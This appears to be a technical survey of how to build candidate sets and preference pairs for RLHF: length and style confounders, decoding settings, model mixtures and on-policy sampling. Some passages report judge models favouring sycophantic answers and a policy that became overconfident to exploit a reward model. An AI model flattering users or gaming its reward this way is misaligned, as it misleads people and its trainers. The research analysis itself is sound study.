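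An easier control is to discard pairs with very unequal lengths. For its tests of other biases in judge models, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) keeps only pairs in which the rejected response is at most twice as long as the chosen one. However, matching on length doesn't remove other differences in style. In *Style over Substance* (2026), a simple classifier predicted 1,625 preferences between descriptions of people's emotions with an F-score of 65.8, given only the length of each description and which model had written it. On the 310 pairs of matched length, it still scored 64.4, while a classifier that used length alone fell from 56.1 to 40.0. The identity of the model evidently carried information about style that length did not, and the paper found almost no other signal after removing style. Pooling candidates from several models can therefore introduce a new confounder.

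### What reward models learn from lopsided data

Developers who can't vary style independently have to hope that a reward model will give it roughly the weight that people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test of this. It covers five features of responses, namely length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to exaggerate it, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other so that traces of rewriting wouldn't favour either side. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three judge models, including GPT-4o.

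The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half the pairs. Judge models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, whereas people chose it about half the time. People also liked lists, so the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. With 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage is uncertain by up to ten points either way, but the gaps for jargon, vagueness and sycophancy are larger than that.

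Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained a list, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet across the five features, exaggerating a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models seem to have learned a strong preference from a slight imbalance in the data. The comparison can't prove that the imbalance caused the preference, because the researchers didn't train models on data without it.

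They tried to correct the models by adding data. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by about four points for lists and sycophancy.

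Part of the reason is that, in every new pair, the feature appears only in the worse response, which makes it correlated with rejection. This confounding in the opposite direction teaches the model that lists are bad rather than irrelevant. It helped with jargon and vagueness, which the models had badly overrated, but went too far with lists, where the models' preferences were already fairly close to people's. To teach a reward model that a feature doesn't matter, the training data has to include it about equally often in chosen and rejected responses.

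### When style is what people want

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on differences in style that ought to matter. For each of the 1,097 items in the finished test, language models answered one question in four different styles. The styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Each of these has five levels, and any two of the four responses are at least eight levels apart in total. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation where that response would be the right one. The two requests for a definition of armed robbery come from this set. For mathematics and programming questions, the researchers checked the answers by program, so a reward model couldn't choose by correctness.

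The best of 24 reward models picked the suitable response from a pair 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best score for picking it from all four responses was 49%, against 25% for guessing. When a request was worded in three slightly different ways, the model with the best score on pairs ranked the four responses in the same order only 58% of the time.

This may be because these models learned a general preference for certain styles and apply it to most prompts. If half the prompts in a dataset call for long answers and half for short ones, a reward model with a single weight for length will learn a weight near zero, as if length didn't matter. To learn when people want a long answer, a reward model needs pairs whose responses differ in length, for both kinds of prompt. The relevant feature in the formula is then length combined with the kind of request.

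The styles in RMGAP are partly confounded with length. Its most fragmented responses average 684 tokens and its most rigorously structured ones average 909, so a reward model could score well on structure just by favouring length. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking. The researchers inspected a fifth of the items, but no people chose among the responses. Zhou and Li also did not examine whether reward models that do better on their test train better policies.

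### Controlling for style can remove real preferences

People sometimes want a particular style, so a method that removes the influence of style everywhere will remove some of what they want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes one such method, concedes that preferences may truly depend on length, because people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it. The organisers of *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website where the public compares chatbots, consider the effects of style hard to separate from genuine preference when users can ask anything.

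In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured the loss. They trained reward models on WebGPT comparisons, which are human choices between answers to open-ended questions. They tested two existing corrections for length, one that changes the training data and another, ODIN, that splits the score into a length part and a quality part. Their own adaptive method also splits the score, but adds the length part back with a weight that depends on the prompt.

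| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures on length-neutral pairs | Failures on length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64% | 19% |
| Changed data | 59.1% | 37% | 44% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39% | 45% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 47% | 30% |

Part of the trade-off in the last two columns arises because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. A reward model that stops favouring long responses is bound to do worse on pairs where raters chose the longer response. The fall in overall accuracy is more informative, but the labels are consistent with two explanations for it. The corrections may have removed a real preference for fuller answers, or the raters may have had a length bias of their own, which a corrected model no longer reproduces.

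Tests of the trained policies give a little support to the view that the value of length depends on the prompt. GPT-4o compared each policy's responses with those of the policy trained on uncorrected rewards. The adaptive method won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, even though its responses were 13% shorter on average. ODIN's policy, with responses 21% shorter, won 28% and lost 31%. The policy trained on changed data, with responses half as long, won 25% and lost 45%. The losses of the shortest responses may be exaggerated, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was one of the features on which judge models, including GPT-4o, differed most from people. But a bias towards length can't explain why the adaptive method beat a policy with longer responses.

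Correcting for length alone can also push a policy towards another unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every 100 tokens. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while holding steady on multiple-choice ones. With no penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. This probably happened because confidence also raised the reward model's scores, so once the penalty offset the benefit of length, the policy gained more by sounding sure. A candidate set that varies only length independently of accuracy would leave this second confounder in place, because a reward model needs confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones to learn to separate confidence from accuracy. Lamparth and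 colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can rule out such a shift, and they recommend measuring several features in the trained policy's responses. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough reported results to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

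## Drawing several responses independently from one model

The simplest way to get a candidate set is to run the policy several times on the same prompt. The runs are independent, so the formulas for coverage and for the best of $n$ apply directly, and a developer can produce all the candidates in parallel. The drawback is that two runs can give the same answer. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) notes that the usual sampling methods add randomness but don't rule this out.

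### From scores to a response

At each step, the policy gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It divides each score $s_i$ by the temperature $T$, takes the exponential, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The policy samples the next token from these probabilities, then scores the whole vocabulary again, given the text so far. This repeats until the policy samples a token that marks the end of the response or the text reaches a length limit. Each new candidate starts from the prompt alone.

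Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that the top token takes all the probability as the temperature approaches zero, and all tokens become equally likely as it approaches infinity. Temperature raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$, so the tokens' ranking by probability never changes. At a temperature of 2, for example, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1.

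### Cutting off the tail

At any point in a response, most tokens in the vocabulary would make no sense as the next token. Each of these tokens is very improbable, but there are thousands of them, and a response contains hundreds of draws. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of producing a token that makes the text incoherent, about 39% of 500-token responses will contain at least one. Truncation methods remove the least probable tokens before each draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

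Say that the first word of an answer about public speaking is "Practise" with probability 50%, "Rehearse" 20%, "Record" 12%, "Join" 9% and "Breathe" 3%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the last 6%. The three common methods make different cuts:

- *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 3$, it keeps "Practise", "Rehearse" and "Record".
- *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, it also keeps "Join", which brings the total to 91%.
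- *Min-p* keeps every token that has at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.05, the threshold is 2.5%, so "Breathe" survives too.

*Top-H Decoding* (2025) describes a weakness in each of top-k, top-p and min-p sampling. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens regardless of how many are plausible. Top-p adapts to this, but a high temperature can flatten the distribution so much that top-p keeps very improbable tokens. Min-p sets its threshold from the most likely token's probability and ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens.

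Truncation can also remove useful answers. If every answer about breathing exercises begins with "Breathe", top-k and top-p at these settings exclude all of them, however many candidates the developer draws.

### Why greedy decoding and beam search give near-duplicates

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give the same response unless small numerical differences between computations change it.

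Beam search looks for the most probable whole text by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, usually between two and five according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). At each step it extends each partial text with every possible token and keeps the most probable results. With two beams, the first step in the example keeps "Practise" and "Rehearse" and permanently discards "Record". If "every" follows "Practise" 40% of the time and "each" 30%, then "Practise every" and "Practise each" have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15. "Rehearse" stays in the search only if some word follows it more than 75% of the time. Otherwise both beams begin with "Practise", and the two finished responses may differ by little more than "every day" and "each day".

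*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this convergence among the drawbacks of beam search, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned the method by 2026. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes one remedy, diverse beam search, which divides the beams into groups and favours differences between the groups. However, many versions measure those differences by comparing words, so they can still produce the same advice in different words.

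### New wording, same idea

Responses drawn independently from one model can differ in wording but share the same main idea. Most of the choices in a response are between words that would serve equally well, such as "talk" and "speech", and sampling varies these freely. The main idea often depends on a few choices, and if the policy strongly favours one option in those choices, nearly every response takes it.

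Temperature affects some features of a model's responses more than others. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), texts written at a temperature of 1 had a vocabulary at least as varied as those written at 0, except for DeepSeek in Czech. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), however, found no systematic effect on style between the same two temperatures. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), where models rated emotions numerically, higher temperatures mostly changed the format and length of the replies and had little effect on the ratings.

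Post-training, which includes RLHF, further reduces the variety of a model's responses. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), models lose variety in meaning more than in vocabulary, and the trained models phrase the same content in different ways. The loss isn't total, since their responses on some tasks still contradicted one another, but it is unclear from the paper whether this reflects a real range of views or just incoherence.

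*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) finds that alignment training reduces diversity most at the start of a response. It measures diversity by the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Alignment training typically cut this by a factor of two to five overall, but at the first positions it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible tokens, changing the temperature or truncation does little to vary the responses. The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, because each token narrows what can sensibly follow.

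In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) tested how the first token affects responses to grade-school maths problems. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most probable first token had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most probable averaged about 1 in 77,000. When they forced the model to begin with the twentieth most probable token and then continue normally, it answered 85.4% of problems correctly, compared with 87.7% when it began with the most probable one. Responses forced to begin with different tokens also varied more in meaning than ordinary samples, even when the researchers excluded the first token from the measurement.

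A higher temperature hardly helps with such lopsided odds. A temperature of 2 turns 50,000 to 1 into about 220 to 1, and Kim and No calculate that eight draws would then include the twentieth opening only 1.4% of the time. It also makes errors more likely at every later step. They instead choose several first tokens at random from the policy's top candidates, with equal probability, and sample the rest of each response as usual. Reinforcement learning on maths problems gave better results with the resulting sets of responses. It is less clear that the method would suit RLHF, because an odd opening to a piece of advice may put the reader off, while a maths solution is no worse for beginning with "First" or "Let".

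### How far to raise the temperature

A higher temperature usually adds some variety in meaning. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that it did so reliably, and Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, found more functionally different answers to open-ended questions as they raised the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model towards 2.0. But the increase can be very small. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 990 ideas from GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.0 and another 990 at 1.5, and the number of categories of idea rose from 22 to 23. A higher temperature also doesn't steadily widen the range of values that responses express.

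The effect of temperature also depends heavily on the model. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) asked models 100 times for the first word that came to mind after a cue. At a temperature of 2, a Mistral model gave an average of 33.8 different words per cue and a Qwen model gave 2.6, compared with 38.4 for people. A temperature that produces varied candidates with one policy may therefore produce near-duplicates with another.

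Raising the temperature beyond some point can reduce variety in meaning. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) had models converse with each other and found the most movement in meaning at intermediate temperatures, possibly because the text at the highest setting was too incoherent to develop an idea. This is a reason to distrust automatic measures that only count different words, since gibberish scores very well on them.

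*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) provides the best recent data on the temperatures at which text breaks down, from tests of 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. On difficult multiple-choice questions, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10 points. At temperatures of 1.0 or below, nearly all the loss occurred in one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

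Almost all the lost points came from responses that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer, and wrong answers didn't increase. In a sample of Llama-3.1 responses that hit the limit, a judge model classed all those from a temperature of 1.3 as degenerate text and all those from 0.7 as coherent but cut off. When La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three of the models, all three collapsed, and they collapsed sooner on the task with longer answers. This would be expected if every token carries a small risk of derailing the text. The tests covered 50 questions per task and measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether the extra variety would have been worth the lost accuracy.

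Hosted models seem to break down at higher temperatures. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, from a temperature of about 1.6, responses from OpenAI models began coherently and then drifted into odd symbols and fragments of other languages. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports nonsense starting at 1.8, and at 2.0 GPT-4o's ideas were often too garbled to categorise. Some reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, don't let users set the temperature.

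Truncation helps mainly by repairing this damage. On models that kept their accuracy, La Rosa found no gain from top-k, top-p or min-p at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.3, every method helped the models that had collapsed. Min-p's developers had claimed greater benefits, and they ran a new study with human judges after critics challenged their evidence. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), the critics' paper, analyses the new results and concludes that min-p was no better than top-p or plain sampling in quality, diversity, or the balance between the two. Min-p's advantages appeared mainly at temperatures where every method did worse than at 1.0.

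It may be better to vary the temperature within a response. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, trace the loss of accuracy on maths problems at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few sensitive positions. They train a small classifier to recognise these positions, then decode greedily there and use a high temperature elsewhere. This gives a better balance of quality and diversity on maths. Such a classifier would be harder to train for advice or opinion, because no program can label the mistakes.

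### How many responses to draw

The quality of the best candidate rises ever more slowly with the number of draws, and so does the number of different ideas. If idea $i$ appears with probability $p_i$, the expected number of different ideas in $n$ draws is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose the policy's answers about public speaking recommend practice 70% of the time, give a plan 15%, offer reassurance 8%, give an exercise 4%, give a blunt tip 2%, and do something else 1%. Four draws contain an average of 2.0 different kinds of answer, 16 draws contain 3.6, and 64 draws contain 5.1. The common kinds usually appear within the first few draws, and most later draws repeat them.

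Xu and Zhang measured how the number of different answers grows as a model gives more responses. They used questions with many acceptable answers, and a classifier decided whether two responses were functionally the same. At a temperature of 0.6, 15 responses from each of four models contained only about four to six different answers on one of their two benchmarks. When they drew up to 200 responses from one of the models, the number of different answers rose further but levelled off.

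The benefit to training also levels off as the sets get larger. In *DCRM* (2025), a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 12.6% before preference training. Training on pairs from sets of five responses raised this to 22.4%, compared with 23.4% for sets of eight. The paper suggests that using a single model limits how varied the responses can be.

More draws can make training worse, depending on how developers use them. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and trained four models on these pairs with DPO. None improved steadily as the sets grew, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. A likely reason is that the rejected response becomes too bad to be informative. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five responses is on average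 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 is 2.7 below. Larger sets helped, up to a point, when the researchers took the rejected response from only five draws and the chosen one from the full set.

Drawing more responses also doesn't help with prompts that the policy handles badly. In the later study *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose the best of 20 responses instead of the best of five for the hardest prompts, and the trained model did no better. Responses from a larger model didn't reliably help either, so the researchers suspect that the limit is how much the policy can learn from those prompts.

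The number of draws can vary by prompt. The method in *BEACON* (2025) starts with three responses and uses their scores to determine whether to draw more, up to 16. It draws fewer responses for prompts whose responses all score alike, since these would give a poor preference pair.

### A current recipe

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a complete procedure of this kind. LLM-jp-4 is a family of openly documented Japanese models, released in versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both reason before they answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the team built a separate set of preference pairs for each version:

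1. Take prompts mostly at random from the fine-tuning data, and add some about safety.
2. Draw four responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, at a temperature of 1.0 and with top-p at 0.95.
3. Have a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, score each response. For most prompts it gives 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and for the added safety prompts 1 to 5 for safety.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response (chosen) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected). If several tie, pick among them at random, with one chosen and up to two rejected responses.
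5. Keep a helpfulness pair only if the best score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2 points. For safety, the best score must be above 3 and the gap at least 1.
6. Drop the pair if one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, in tokens.

This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one, which the team used for two passes of DPO training.

The minimum score in step 5 addresses Lambert's point that a chosen response may only be the best of a bad set, and the minimum gap discards sets in which the judge's scores differ little. Step 6 reduces the confounding effect of length but doesn't remove it, because the longer answer could still win most of the remaining pairs. Step 6 also checks length only after the scores have selected the best and worst responses, so a prompt can be lost if those two differ too much in length, even when the second-best response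 would have made a good pair.

The number of pairs gives a rough idea of how often the sampled answers differed too little. For one collection of maths problems, the smaller model produced 5,000 pairs when told to reason briefly and only 874 when told to reason at length. Longer reasoning may have made all four answers correct more often, but the team also excluded sequences of more than 64,000 tokens, which could also have lowered the count.

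### Settings to start from

A temperature of 1.0 with top-p at 0.95 is a sensible first choice. At this setting, the candidates come from nearly the same distribution that training will adjust, and 12 of La Rosa's 13 models kept their accuracy at a temperature of 1.0 even without truncation. Setting the temperature explicitly is better than relying on a default. The defaults La Rosa collected range from 0.6 to 1.0, but Mistral recommends 0.15 for some of its models. At 0.15, the top token in the three-token example would have a probability of 99.9%.

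A useful check before generating a full dataset is to run a few dozen prompts at temperature 0.7 and at the intended temperature, then compare the share of responses that hit the length limit. The check doesn't require reference answers. La Rosa treated a 20-percentage-point rise in that share between 0.7 and 1.3 as a sign of a fragile model. For such a model, lowering the temperature or truncating the sampling distribution more strongly recovers most of the loss.

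Four or five responses per prompt are enough for preference pairs, since the measured gains beyond five are small and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a large set can do harm. For best-of-n, 16 responses are reasonable if the scorer is reliable. If the responses in a sampled set still repeat one idea in different words, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 is unlikely to help and may start to damage the text. Varying the first token is easy to try, but if that fails, the variety has to come from a different prompt or model.

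## Using several models, versions or instructions

Changing the model or the prompt replaces the policy's distribution with a different one, whereas raising the temperature only flattens it. An answer that the policy gives once in 1,000 samples may be another model's usual answer. But raters then judge responses the policy would rarely write, and their choices may reveal little about the ones it usually writes.

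### What each change mostly varies

A developer can use other models, larger or smaller models from one family, or checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. Another option is to keep the model and change its instructions. These usually go in the system prompt, a text that the model reads before the user's question. It might contain a principle ("be honest about what you don't know"), a persona ("you are a retired theatre director") or a few worked examples of questions and answers. The effects overlap, but as a rule of thumb:

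| Change | What it mostly varies |
|---|---|
| Model size within a family | Quality |
| Model family | Style, and content to a lesser extent |
| Checkpoint | Whatever training was changing at the time, often only slightly |
| Principle | Emphasis, such as caution or completeness |
| Persona | Tone and point of view |
| Worked examples | Format, length and level of detail |

A model told to answer as a theatre director might respond to the public-speaking question with breathing and posture exercises. A model shown two worked examples that end in numbered steps would probably write a plan.

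Changing the instructions doesn't introduce another model's style, because the policy still writes every response. But developers usually leave the added instruction out of the training data. If the policy would almost never recommend posture exercises without the persona instruction, that answer affects training much like one from another model.

### UltraFeedback and Llama 2

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the best-known mixture of models, *UltraFeedback*. They picked four of 17 models at random to answer each of 63,967 prompts, and GPT-4 scored the responses. The models ranged from GPT-4 itself down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Ten of the 17 belonged to the LLaMA series, so the pool was less varied than its size suggests.

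The system prompt for each response also included a randomly chosen principle. The team wrote one principle for each of four aims (following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), and GPT-4 used each one as an example to write ten more.

Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model because, if one family's responses were always the best, a reward model could learn to recognise that family's style instead of quality. With Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in the pool, the same style appears in both better and worse responses. This separates style from quality only for families that include weak models. Both GPT models in the pool were strong for their time, so a response in the GPT style was still likely to be good.

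Weak models can be worth including. In *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), a similar dataset for programming, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average scores, but for 73% of the prompts the preferred response came from a model other than these two. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared subsets of UltraFeedback that contained only the strongest, middling or weakest models, and concluded that GPT-4's preference labels mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses. Model pools have since grown, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters.

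To get varied responses for Llama 2 (2023), Meta sampled from different versions of the model at varying temperatures. Raters compared two responses, each from a different version, and Meta kept collecting comparisons on newer versions as training went on.

### A mixture from 2026

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, needed sets of five responses with a clear order from best to worst. They sampled 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback's sources and generated one response with each of five settings. All the models were instruction-tuned versions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the responses. These are the results for the 3,854 prompts with a complete set:

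| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Mean score | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 18.7 | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 17.6 | 22% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 17.3 | 28% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 16.7 | 16% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 2% | 80% |

Haldar and colleagues then removed every set in which two neighbours in the ranking scored less than 0.5 apart, including 444 sets with exact ties. This left 2,279 prompts, of which they used 1,675 for training.

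The Llama model had a slightly lower mean score than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at the same settings, but it gave both the best and the worst response more often. A developer would hope for this when adding a model from a different family, because best-of-n benefits from a model that is sometimes much better than the others, even if its average is lower. However, the reward model is built on Llama 3.1, so it may favour responses from that family.

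The smallest model contributes little beyond bad responses. Its mean score is almost 13 points below the next lowest, while the other four models' scores are within two points of each other. A comparison it will almost certainly lose carries little information, as with the lopsided pairs discussed earlier. A policy trained on these pairs could also learn to avoid any features typical of a small model's writing.

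Training on more of the five ranked responses made the policy better at ordering new sets. But the new sets came from the same five settings, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the source of each response.

### Different models, similar answers

Using more models doesn't necessarily produce more ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every question 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers converted the responses to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculated the similarity between them. A similarity close to 1 means two texts mean nearly the same thing.

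Adding a second model seems to increase variety, but often only slightly. When one model answered the same question several times, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between responses from different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o averaged 0.81, although their developers are unrelated.

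Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but comparing against them exaggerates the convergence. Most of those pairs answered different questions, whereas any two answers to the same question share a topic, whatever they say about it. Jiang and colleagues note that this range isn't a matched baseline.

The examples are more convincing. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 responses to "Write a metaphor about time", they saw two main clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in descriptions of an iPhone case. The researchers suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from each other's output, but couldn't establish the cause.

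Whether another model helps depends on its habits. If model $m$ gives some kind of response with probability $p_m$, a set with one response from each model has

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \prod_m (1-p_m)$$

If the policy and three other models each recommend a concrete exercise 4% of the time, one response from each gives a 15% chance of at least one exercise, the same as four responses from the policy. If one of the other models instead recommends an exercise half the time, the chance rises to 56%. Adding one model that behaves differently therefore helps more than adding many that behave like the policy.

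### Why the policy's own responses matter

Responses are on-policy if the current version of the model being trained generated them, and off-policy if another model or an older version did. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts responses from a recent checkpoint as on-policy.

The main argument for on-policy responses is that training should correct mistakes the policy makes. Suppose the policy tends to repeat its opening advice after three paragraphs. If the candidates all come from models that don't do this, no pair contains the repetition, so raters can't reject it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about failures that arise only when a model continues text it has begun. Training on curated responses may improve how the policy ranks them without correcting those failures.

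Another reason comes from DPO, which raises the probability of one response relative to another. If the policy would almost never write either response, this may have little effect on what it does write. A separate reward model has a related problem, because as the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones raters judged.

For this reason, developers often collect new comparisons partway through training. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) calls this standard practice and cites Llama 2 and Bai and colleagues' assistant as examples. Online DPO goes furthest, with a rater or reward model judging new responses at every training step, but this requires a lot of resources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a less demanding compromise, generating a batch of the policy's own responses before training and mixing it with an existing off-policy dataset.

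### PILAF

The usual way to get an on-policy pair is to draw both responses from the current policy. Feng and colleagues argue that this trains the policy inefficiently. Their method, PILAF, also uses the starting model, and generates each pair as follows:

1. With probability one half, draw both responses from the current policy.
2. Otherwise, draw one response from an "optimistic" version of the policy and one from a "conservative" version.

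The optimistic version exaggerates the changes that training has made so far, and the conservative version partly reverses them. For each possible next token, let $h$ be the current policy's score and $h_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model's score. The two versions replace $h$ with

$$h^+ = (1+\beta)h - \beta h_{\text{ref}}, \qquad h^- = (1-\beta)h + \beta h_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty in RLHF. Feng and colleagues set it to 0.1. Say that only two tokens are possible, and that training has raised the probability of one of them from 20% to 40%. The optimistic version gives it 42% and the conservative version 38%. The difference is small, but it can build up over hundreds of tokens.

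The reasoning behind the scheme starts from the Bradley-Terry formula. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's implied reward difference between two responses, and $\Delta^*$ the true difference. In ordinary preference training, the correction from a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta)$, the error in the predicted probability. But the most direct way to increase the true reward (with the usual penalty) is to make corrections proportional to $\Delta^* - \Delta$, the error in the reward difference.

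The two corrections differ because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. When the errors are small, ordinary training shrinks the correction by a factor equal to the sigmoid's slope:

$$\sigma'(\Delta) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}}$$

Pairs with a large $\Delta$ therefore count for too little. PILAF compensates by generating such pairs more often. If we ignore the constants that make the probabilities sum to 1, as the practical version does, a pair becomes $(2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta})/4$ times as common as under ordinary sampling. For example, a pair with $\Delta = 2$ becomes 2.4 times as common. Multiplying this factor by the slope gives 1/4 for every pair, which removes the distortion.

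Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using a reward model in place of human raters. In the second round of iterative DPO, PILAF reached an average reward of −9.80, compared with −10.16 for ordinary sampling, and its KL divergence from the starting model was 25, compared with 35. It matched the other methods' final rewards after roughly 40% less training time. With online DPO, its reward was about the same as ordinary sampling's (−4.88 versus −4.96), but its KL divergence was lower (15 versus 22).

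PILAF needs the same number of comparisons as ordinary sampling but 1.5 times as much computation to generate the responses. It has no effect in the first round, when the policy and the starting model are identical. It also varies responses only by moving them towards or away from the starting model, so if neither model produces an exercise, PILAF is unlikely to produce one. The results may be less favourable when people make the comparisons, because the reward model's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the derivation assumes.

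### Which source trains a better policy

*DCRM* compared the same models trained on response pairs from different sources. Its main comparison appears to strongly favor on-policy data. The Llama 2 model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 22.4% when trained on its own responses, but only 14.1% when trained on pairs with one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B.

The comparison is unfair, however. The Llama 2 pairs were the best and worst of five responses, while the other pairs were single draws from each model. The appendix contains results that help to separate the source of the responses from the selection:

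| Source of the pairs | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Own responses, best and worst of five | 22.4% | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, best and worst of five | 19.6% | 27.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, best and worst of five | 15.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Mistral-7B, best and worst of five | 15.5% | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Two other models, one response each | 14.1% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
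| Two other models, widest score gap from five each | 16.2% | 21.7% | 24.4% |

(For Gemma, the two other models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.)

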